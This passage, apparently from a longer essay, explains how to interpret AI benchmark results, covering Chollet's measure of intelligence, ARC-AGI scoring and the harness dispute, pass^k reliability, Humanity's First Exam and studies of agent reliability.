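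Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether models could carry out a long task when given both the knowledge and the plan it required. The models still failed as the task grew longer. They were also more likely to make a mistake when their context contained their earlier mistakes, which could help explain why the error rate rises as the task goes on. Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning before each answer reduced it.

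*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) went further by giving every step to a separate agent. Several agents answer each step, and the system accepts an answer once it leads by a set number of votes. In a simple case with two possible answers per step and independent votes that are each right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of one vote produces an error once in 100 steps, and requiring a lead of four produces one about once in 96 million. A 20-disk tower takes 1,048,575 moves, so a system requiring a lead of four would solve it without error about 99% of the time. The real system completed a task of over a million steps without a mistake.

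This shows that a model can make individual moves reliably enough for voting to correct the remaining errors. It doesn't show that a model could complete the puzzle alone, because the surrounding software divides up the task and corrects the errors. Whether the original failure was one of reasoning depends partly on what "reasoning" means. The models Apple tested were bad at reasoning if it includes carrying out a long procedure exactly, but the Tower of Hanoi results are weak evidence that they didn't understand the procedure.

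The models in that study date from early 2025, so their collapse points don't describe current systems, though newer models may still have the same difficulty. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models including GPT-5 Pro on nine families of puzzles, also describes a sharp collapse once a puzzle is longer than a model can keep track of. The Apple group did not test people on the puzzles, and many adults would surely make a mistake if they had to write down 255 moves without a set of disks.

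### Success without competence

A good score can mislead as badly as a poor one. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small, unconscious movements by his questioners. Hans failed when he couldn't see anyone who knew the answer.

Image classifiers' high accuracy on photographs suggested that they recognised objects by shape, as people do. But many convolutional networks labelled a picture of a cat with elephant skin "elephant", which showed that they relied heavily on texture. Firestone notes that the networks could learn to use shape. After Robert Geirhos and colleagues trained them on pictures whose texture didn't indicate the object, the networks labelled such images "cat". The earlier networks hadn't needed that ability to classify ordinary photographs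 correctly.

This mistake is easy to make with language models because they do so well on exams, which, as Mitchell observes, are a poorer guide to a model's other abilities than to a person's. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) turns this into a criticism of benchmarks. Its title refers to the fake villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. The paper defines a Potemkin as a case where a model correctly answers "keystone questions", which would normally show that somebody understands a concept, but doesn't understand the concept. It describes such cases as pervasive.

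No exam can ask everything about a concept, so examiners choose a few questions that people who misunderstand it tend to get wrong. This works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of familiar ways. If a model can misunderstand a concept in a way that no person would, it may answer all of those questions correctly and still go wrong elsewhere. A benchmark that is valid for people could therefore fail to measure whether a model understands the concept, even if nobody had leaked the questions.

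A model might correctly explain that in an ABAB verse the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, then fail to follow that scheme when writing a verse. A person who explained the scheme so clearly would rarely do that. The definition probably appears many times in the model's training data, so repeating it is weak evidence of understanding. A better test would also require the model to recognise the scheme in new verses, write a verse that follows it, and repair one that breaks it.

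A model that correctly defines an ABAB rhyme scheme but writes a verse that doesn't follow it may understand the scheme and be poor at judging sounds, since it learns from written text. To check, we could give it ready-made rhyming pairs and ask it to arrange them in an ABAB pattern. If it succeeded, the problem would lie with rhyme, but if it still put them in the wrong order, its definition would look much more like recitation. People can also recite definitions they can't apply, so claiming that models do this more than people requires testing people on the same questions.

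### How to read a failure

Three checks cover most of the cases above:

1. Did people and the system have comparable instructions, practice, time and tools? If they didn't, the gap may have little to do with the ability in question.
2. Does a small change in conditions restore success? In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning solved 0.3% of logic puzzles when it had to answer directly. On a set of 30 puzzles it solved 30% when it could work in steps and correct itself. Such a change is evidence of competence only if it doesn't supply the ability being tested.
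3. Do the errors form a pattern? Scattered slips suggest a sound method carried out unreliably. If a system breaks the same rule again and again, it more likely has the wrong method or none.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to get three actors and three agents across the river. It usually made only a few legal moves, and its first illegal move came as early as move 4. The instructions may have caused the failure. In an attempt with two pairs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the rule about actors and agents was unclear, then flagged a legal position as a problem. No people took the test, so we don't know how many of them the wording would have confused. Limits on time and memory are unlikely explanations, since the solution has 11 moves and the same model could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi nearly every time.

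For the same reason, small slips are unlikely to have added up to the failure. A model that gets one move in 500 wrong would make 11 moves without a mistake about 98% of the time. The false alarm suggests trouble with this rule, though a single example can't establish a pattern. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had rarely met larger versions of the puzzle in training.

The failure is therefore good evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't reliably solve this puzzle as worded, but much weaker evidence about its reasoning in general. A tester could learn more by stating the rule in plainer words, adding a worked example with two pairs, and giving the same page to a group of adults. If the model then solved the puzzle, the original instructions were the obstacle. If it still broke the rule while the adults followed it, its failure would resemble Nim's.

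## How efficiently a system learns an unfamiliar task

If two systems fail the same river-crossing puzzle, one might need a single worked example to learn to solve it and the other ten thousand. Testing them only after all that practice would produce equal scores.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. On this view, skill is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by building knowledge of the task into a program or by letting the program practise without limit. KataGo is stronger than any person at ordinary Go after a huge number of games against itself, but we can't infer from its strength how quickly it could learn another game.

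### Chollet's formula

Chollet measures knowledge by the length of computer programs. He takes the shortest program that would solve a task well enough and defines three quantities relative to its length:

- Prior knowledge, P, is the share of the solution that the system already contains before it starts learning.
- Experience, E, is the relevant information that the system receives while learning. Only information that is new to the system counts. If a fast learner has absorbed everything useful after ten rounds of practice and a slow one needs a hundred, Chollet counts ten rounds for the first and a hundred for the second, even if both sit through all hundred.
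- Generalisation difficulty, GD, is the share of the solution still missing when one combines the system's starting knowledge with the simplest program that gets everything right in practice.

The simplest rule that fits the training examples may lack information needed for the test. Suppose a system has to label numbers true or false, and is trained on two examples: −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The simplest rule that fits is that numbers above zero are true. If the test includes −0.1, and the right label is true, the rule fails. A longer program that stored both training numbers and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right.

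For one task and one course of practice, the central quantity is GD ÷ (P + E). The full formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value we place on reaching it. C is a course of practice that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum leaves out courses that don't reach that level, so a system that learns a task only some of the time scores lower.

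Suppose two hypothetical systems each start with 20% of a solution. The first gets another 30% from practice and works out the remaining 50% itself. The second practises on nearly every case the test could contain, so it gets another 75% from practice and has to work out only 5%. Both solve the task perfectly.

first system: 0.50 ÷ (0.20 + 0.30) = 1.00

second system: 0.05 ÷ (0.20 + 0.75) ≈ 0.05

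With still more practice, GD would reach zero and so would the result, even though the test score stayed at 100%.

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly for a real system, because there is no general way to find the shortest program that solves a task. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for designing tests and accepts that other definitions may be valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence, which is all a test of learning needs to assume.

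### Learning before the task and during it

The distinction between P and E matters when somebody says that AI learns slowly. A language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so by that measure it is a very inefficient learner. Yet it may pick up a new rule from two or three examples in its prompt. Its parameters don't change while it does this, so whatever it learns about the new task has to stay in the text it is working from. This restriction later became central to a dispute about how to test such models.

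To hold prior knowledge constant, Chollet argued that a fair test for people and machines should rely only on what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which people have from birth or soon after. It includes an expectation that objects persist when out of sight, an understanding that some things pursue goals, and a basic sense of number and geometry. He also wrote that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more prior knowledge than this. Frontier models hardly meet that condition, because they have trained on a great deal of writing about puzzles and games. Their results on Chollet's tests are better evidence of how they learn during a task than of how efficiently they learn overall.

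### Two sets of grid puzzles

Chollet published his first test, ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. ARC-AGI-2, which followed in March 2025, has the same format, but its rules have several steps. The average puzzle takes people about 30 seconds in the first version and 300 seconds in the second.

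More than 400 untrained people took ARC-AGI-2. According to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, their average score was 60%, and at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. Models were far behind at first:

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Early result | about 20% (winner of a 2020 contest) | 3% (OpenAI's o3, 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 93.0% | 68.8% |
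| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the two tests, and those for Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Costs also fell. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 52.9% for $1.90 per puzzle, while the human participants received $5 per puzzle plus a fee for showing up.

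Some of this improvement may have come from practice. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, kept the official puzzles secret, but they resemble the public ones. A developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat this millions of times. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that something like this happened, deliberately or not. It points out that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in its reasoning, used the tests' colour code, in which 3 means green, although the prompt hadn't mentioned colours. This is good evidence that the model had trained on such puzzles, but it doesn't show how much the training raised its score.

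### Games without instructions

For the third version, released in March 2026, ARC Prize hired game developers to build 135 small video games. Each game uses a 64-by-64 grid with up to 16 colours, and the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, and has to explore to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

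Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The developers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked each game for novelty, using an idea close to Chollet's formula. Two games counted as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

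Of the games, 25 are public. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test frontier models through their developers' servers, and keeps the remaining 55 for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different rules, so practice on the public set should help less than it did with the grid puzzles.

### Scoring by number of actions

A plain count of completed games would reward a program that tried everything until something worked. ARC Prize therefore compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people took when they first saw the game. Its score is Relative Human Action Efficiency. For a level on which the human baseline is h actions and the AI system takes a:

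level score = min(1.15, h ÷ a)²

If the baseline is 40 actions and a model takes 50, its score is (40 ÷ 50)² = 64%. A model that takes 80 actions, twice the baseline, scores 25%. ARC Prize ends an official attempt once the model has taken five times as many actions as the baseline, so any completed level scores at least 4%.

The formula printed in the paper would allow a very fast player to score 1.15², or 132%. The paper's text and ARC Prize's online rules both set the maximum at 115%, which is presumably what the foundation intended. The discrepancy only affects levels that a model finishes in fewer actions than the baseline.

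Later levels count for more, in proportion to their number. In a game with six levels, the last is worth 6/21 of the total and the first only 1/21:

game score = the smaller of (Σ l × level score) ÷ (Σ l) and (Σ l for completed levels) ÷ (Σ l)

A model that finishes only the first four of six levels, with 64% on each, gets a game score of 0.64 × 10/21, or about 30%. With perfect play on those four levels, its maximum would be 10/21, or about 48%. The final score is the average over all games.

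A system's score can therefore be lower than the share of games it solves. In July 2026 Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, mistook the score for that share, taking 7.8% to mean that the model solved fewer than one game in ten. A model would score only 6.25% if it completed a quarter of the games but took twice as many actions as people.

### How well do people do?

ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games. It tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. Each person had one attempt at a game they had never seen, was asked to stop after 20 minutes and had to stop at 30. They received a fee for the 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

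"100%" means that somebody solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. These results add up to 145 completed games in 342 attempts, a success rate of 42%. In 19 of the 25 games, at most half of the players finished. Everyone completed the game coded r11l, but only 2 of 14 players completed bp35.

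*momom2's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, calls the contrast between 100% for people and below 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", which means choosing an analysis because it gives the desired result. The complaint is partly fair, because the human figure is based on whether at least two people could finish a game, while the AI figure measures how efficiently a model played on average. But the gap at launch was also very large on a common measure. OpenAI later used the published records to estimate that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, while the best model at launch scored 0.50% on the semi-private ones.

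Momom2 also described the score as almost a yes-or-no measure of whether a system matches the best human, which is too strong. A player who takes 20% more actions than the baseline still scores 69% on the level. The baseline was originally the number of actions taken by the second-best player, not the best, and one lucky early choice could decide it. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed it to the median number of actions among players who had completed the level (or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of players was even). The new baseline, together with a higher cap on the level score, raised scores slightly.

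### From half a percent to the top of the scale

On the new scoring, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest launch score, 0.50%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had reported 0.25% for the same model under the old rules, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.37%. Progress was slow for a few months and then very fast:

| Model | Score on the semi-private games, Standard harness |
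|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize published a second score for it, 99.9%, on the same games but with a different harness. ARC Prize had added this harness, which it calls the Provider Adapter, after a dispute with OpenAI that summer.

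### The dispute over what a model may remember

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but scored 7.8% on simple-looking games. Its paper *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part, including the early moves.

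OpenAI replaced this with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. The new score is still below the 48% OpenAI estimates for the average human tester, but much closer than the official scores suggested. This doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Claude Opus 5, whose 30.2% came from the harder private games in the official harness.

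ARC Prize had reason to distrust special harnesses. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one while working with a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of the game tr87, but in bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it. A harness can evidently contain its designers' understanding of particular games, so a score obtained with one partly measures that understanding.

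Letting a model keep its own reasoning is a different kind of help, because it adds no knowledge of the games. Chollet accepted this distinction in his reply, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but said general settings available to every customer were fair. He admitted that results could be hard to compare if companies used different settings, but considered this acceptable if everyone reported the settings and the cost.

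Both harnesses are now on the official leaderboard. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, in which it can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize keeps this score because it allows like-for-like comparisons between companies, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. GPT-6 Astra's results depended heavily on which one it used:

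| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The 99.9% is the best of several runs, but the worst run with the Provider Adapter still scored 96.7%. With the Standard harness, the amount of reasoning made a large difference to the score, probably because the model had to reconstruct much of the game at each turn.

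News reports often compare GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those scores come from different harnesses, and that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. For a comparison with people, though, the Provider Adapter seems fairer, because human players don't lose their train of thought after every key press. A low score from a system that does lose it is weak evidence of a lack of ability, for the reasons that apply to competence and performance generally. The Standard harness does test the useful skill of deciding what to write down, but the people in San Francisco didn't have to show that skill to finish a game.

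### Fewer actions than people

The ARC Prize Foundation had expected AI to remain less action-efficient than people. It thought that even a system that solved a game would need many more actions than a person to find out how the game worked. Early results supported this. In a 2025 contest on a preview version, the winning program scored 12.58% by learning which actions changed the screen and trying as many of them as it could.

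GPT-6 Astra did not fit this expectation. At its maximum reasoning setting and with the Provider Adapter, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize now describes frontier models as nearly all-or-nothing. Once a model has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people. The expectation still holds for brute-force search programs.

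GPT-6 Astra's notes give some idea of how it managed this. The model recorded rules and plans in its own compact shorthand, including each object's position and the exact order of its next moves. When ARC Prize tested it in another harness where it could run code, it built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote programs for finding routes, for combat and for the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against the screen. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together. The 96% came from the Provider Adapter runs, not from this harness.

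The human baseline for each level includes only people who completed it, so at later levels the model is compared with the more successful players. In this respect, "fewer actions than the median person" understates the model's result.

Other conditions favoured the model. ARC Prize paid people bonuses for completing games, not for using few actions, and gave them limited time to earn them. Pressing a key to see what happens can be quicker than thinking the move through. The model had no such reason to hurry, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a study of the benchmark, confirms that only actions in the game count towards the score, however long the system computes between them. People might well have used fewer actions if they had earned a bonus for each one they saved. The result supports the claim that GPT-6 Astra learned these games with less interaction than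 people did under the test's conditions, but it doesn't show that people couldn't have done better.

The models may have been at a disadvantage because they receive each screen as text, whereas people see a picture. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, rather than planning, determines scores on the benchmark. ARC Prize had concluded before the launch that perception was not the limiting factor, because Claude Opus 4.6 could score 97.1% on tr87 in the same format with the Duke harness. But that harness might have helped interpret the screen. The result shows that a model can play from text, but the model may still interpret text less easily than a person interprets a picture.

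GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The human testers cost roughly $12.78 per attempted game, plus the $5 for each success, or about $35 per completed game at the 42% success rate on the public games. People would probably cost more on the harder private games, but GPT-6 Astra was still several times as expensive. ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a player's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity. A fair comparison with that figure would use the cost of the model's electricity, not the price OpenAI charges.

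### Practice before the first move

An efficient player may have learned the rules during the game or already had much of the necessary knowledge. In Chollet's terms, counting actions gives a rough measure of experience (E), but the score doesn't account for priors (P). A developer could generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them until it recognised most kinds of rule within a few moves. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this domain-specific overfitting and says that the official leaderboard should discount it as far as possible, but outsiders can't easily find out what data a company used to train its models.

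Results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, give some reason to suspect that this happened with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. According to The Decoder, Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In one puzzle based on common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it can't have learned them from the game. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, says the pattern is consistent with training on games of this kind but can't show what data Anthropic used.

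This evidence comes from one model on a few games, and ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's higher score to better reasoning. Practice and better reasoning are compatible explanations, since training on puzzle games could also improve a model's general ability to explore and test ideas. People also had relevant practice, since many of the testers had probably played video games and all had spent years learning how objects behave. Testing on new games unlike anything a developer could have anticipated would separate the two explanations. If GPT-6 Astra also learned those games in fewer actions than people, practice on the genre would be a much weaker explanation for its success.

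### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI after the model learned ARC Prize's games in fewer actions than people, although it had written, when it released its human data, that "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human." Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW.

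This condition predates the result. ARC Prize says it warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its definition of AGI covers every skill a person can acquire, and 135 games are a small sample of those. The earlier slogan was looser, and readers could easily have taken it as a promise. *ARC-AGI-3* set a narrower condition for beating the benchmark itself, which was to match human action efficiency on average across all the private games. GPT-6 Astra met that condition on the semi-private games with the Provider Adapter but not with the Standard harness. The other 55 private games belong to a separate competition, whose entrants run their systems offline on a single graphics chip.

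The games also leave out much of what makes learning hard elsewhere. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a player can trust a rule after seeing it work once or twice. Each level has a fixed goal, and the game shows when the player has reached it. The player has a handful of possible actions and unlimited time to choose one, and most games take people a few minutes. Someone learning to teach a class or run a restaurant has to decide what counts as doing it well, and gets delayed and misleading feedback from people who change their behaviour in response to what the learner does. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it is now looking for ways to test open-ended innovation.

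## Reliability across repeated attempts and small variations

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support the claim that it can learn such games. A company that wants to run a system unattended thousands of times a day also needs to know how often it fails at tasks it can usually do.

### At least once and every time

Suppose a model gets a question right with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the chance that all of them do, are then:

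pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

In 2024 Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k along with τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. With more attempts, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, and even a small error rate soon separates them:

| Success on one attempt | All 4 attempts succeed | All 16 attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 85% |
| 98% | 92% | 72% |
| 96% | 85% | 52% |
| 90% | 66% | 19% |

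In every row, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 99.99% or higher.

Pass@k is a sensible measure when something can check the answers. A mathematician can let a model attempt a proof a hundred times if Lean rejects the 99 bad ones. Without a checker, the user has several answers and doesn't know which to believe. Pass@k can also overstate a model's ability on questions with few plausible answers. A model that guesses at random among three, four and five mugs will give the right number at least once in four attempts about 80% of the time.

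### Failures that cluster

The table assumes that every question is equally risky. Compare two invented models on the same 100 questions:

| | Chance of success on each question | Average on one attempt | All 16 attempts succeed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% on all 100 | 98% | 72% |
| Model B | 100% on 96, 50% on the other 4 | 98% | 96% |

Model B's failures cluster in four questions. If a model gets all 16 attempts at a question right more often than its average success rate raised to the 16th power would predict, it must be more likely to fail on some questions than on others. Clustering helps model B's owner, who can find the four questions by asking each one several times, then give them to a person.

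Clustering doesn't help with a single job made up of many unrelated steps. If a job consists of 16 questions picked at random from the 100, both models finish it without a mistake about 72% of the time. The models differ when someone repeats the same job. Model A has about a 72% chance of finishing any job without a mistake, on every attempt. About half of jobs contain none of the four bad questions, and model B gets those right every time, but it fails the rest at least half the time.

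Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks. If one mistake ruins the task and the model never notices it, a model that is 96% accurate at each step will fail just over half of 17-step tasks, and one that is 98% accurate will fail just over half of 35-step tasks. An agent that checks its work can do better.

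### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's test, published in November 2026, measures both kinds of consistency, across repeated attempts and across small variations. Kelly and colleagues started from mistakes that people had shared on social media and used them to work out which elementary abilities to test. They then wrote new questions, each aimed at one ability, and kept those that met three criteria:

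- Simplicity: it is easy to explain both the task and the mistake.
- Relatability: people can solve it with common sense or perception, without expert knowledge.
- Shock value: a frontier model's failure looks absurd next to the other things it can do.

The finished test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has a starting question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The models had no web search and couldn't run code.

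The main score, family pass^4, is the share of families in which a model gets all 16 answers right, four for each prompt. Faisal says the models answered each prompt six times, so the score is presumably an estimate of the result for four attempts. The usual method would count a prompt with five right answers out of six as one third, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four attempts leave out the wrong answer.

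The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. All five reached 100% when only one of four attempts had to succeed, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on family pass^4. If its mistakes had been spread evenly, it would have passed only about 70% of families, so its mistakes are heavily concentrated in a few everyday questions of this kind, and it answers most others reliably.

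The top five models differ by about 2 points on single attempts but by 12 on the stricter whole-family score. The lowest of the five, Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5% on whole families. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. With only 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a margin of error of four or five points either way, so small differences near the top may be due to chance.

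Mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths make up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Images appear in 58% of the prompts, so a prompt with an image produced at least about twice as many errors as one without. Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols. This is consistent with models misreading the picture, since more reasoning from a wrong count still leads to a wrong answer.

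Google reports that frontier models made significant progress on the test in six months, but some of that progress may come from how the questions were chosen. The selection used five models from the first half of 2026, and a single chance error by one of them was enough to include a question. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors played no part in the selection. This gives the newer models an advantage in the comparison, much like the one the old ImageNet pictures had over the new ones.

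Even a perfect score would not show that a model never fails. Each model gave 3,264 answers, six per prompt. If all of them had been right and errors were independent, the true error rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. The uncertainty is greater if errors cluster on particular questions, because the test may not include those questions.

### People make slips too

According to Faisal, four independent raters answered each starting question, and every question in the final set had correct answers from at least three of them. The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' 96% to 98%.

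If that average covers the final set, all four raters were right on about 63% of the questions, and exactly one was wrong on each of the rest. The human and model scores are only roughly comparable, because the models also answered the variations and because dropping questions that confused two or more raters raises the human score. But the human average doesn't support the idea that ordinary people would get a perfect score. Faisal reports no human result for whole families, so the test doesn't show whether people or models are more consistent.

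Pass^4 is hard to measure for a person because someone who sees the same neon sign four times in a row will remember their previous answer. Raising 90.8% to the 16th power, which gives 21%, would be a poor way to estimate human reliability because it assumes that everyone is equally likely to get every question wrong.

Researchers can avoid the memory problem by waiting before they repeat a test. In 2012 Bradford Ulery and colleagues asked 72 fingerprint examiners to repeat comparisons they had made about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints matched and 90.1% of those that they did not. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive" rather than the opposite verdict. Professionals therefore change about one in ten of these judgements, though fingerprints are much harder to read than a neon sign.

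For simpler work, safety engineers have long used typical human error rates. A method called HEART, which J. C. Williams developed in Britain in the 1980s, starts from values such as these:

| Kind of task | Errors per 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Fairly simple, done quickly or with little attention | 9 |
| Routine, well practised and quick | 2 |
| Completely familiar and well designed, with time to correct mistakes | 0.04 |

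These are starting values for an engineer to adjust, and they were not measured on people counting mugs. Still, the raters' 9% error rate is close to the table's rate for a simple task done in a hurry, and the best models' 2% to 4% is close to its rate for routine, practised work. People make far fewer errors when they have time to look again.

People also did better than the models in *Bot or Human?* (2023), which looked for questions that could tell a person from a chatbot. They scored 100% on most short text tasks meant to be easy, such as counting letters or substituting them by a rule. Only 6% passed a memory task and 2% a calculation task, both easy for the models of the day. The models' failures in that study are long out of date, but the human scores show how much the comparison depends on the task.

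### Does reliability improve with accuracy?

The most thorough attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy concerns agents, which are systems that use a model to take actions such as browsing the web or changing a booking. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into twelve measures:

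| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources |
| Robustness | How much success survives faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm it does when it breaks them |

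The overall score averages the first three and excludes safety, because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%.

The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents made five attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web research and files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. The group left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. The agents were more accurate on the 26 tasks than on all 50, and their confidence matched their results more closely, since a faulty answer key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident.

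Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose a lot, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most agents coped well with simulated technical faults, but some did noticeably worse when the instructions were reworded. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and were sometimes less consistent.

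The way the group measured consistency explains part of this. For a task on which the agent succeeds in a share p of its runs:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

An agent's consistency on a task is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Four successes in five runs give 0.36. A hypothetical old agent that solves two of ten tasks every time and fails the other eight every time would have a consistency of 1. A new agent that solves six of the ten every time and the other four half the time would have a consistency of only 0.6, even though it does at least as well on every task and raises the share of tasks solved five times out of five from 20% to about 61%.

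The measure suits its purpose of capturing how variable an agent's behaviour is. An office may well prefer software that never handles refunds to software that handles them correctly every other time. But a consistency score can stay flat while dependable successes, which pass^k measures, keep growing. Rabanser and colleagues call their measures independent of accuracy, but that can't hold at the top of the scale, because an agent that succeeds at everything is also perfectly consistent.

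How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether anyone will catch its mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful to a programmer who reviews its work, but unacceptable for issuing refunds that nobody checks. Estimates of how long a task AI can handle also depend on the required success rate, which researchers usually set at 50% or 80%.

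### Capable models that break easily

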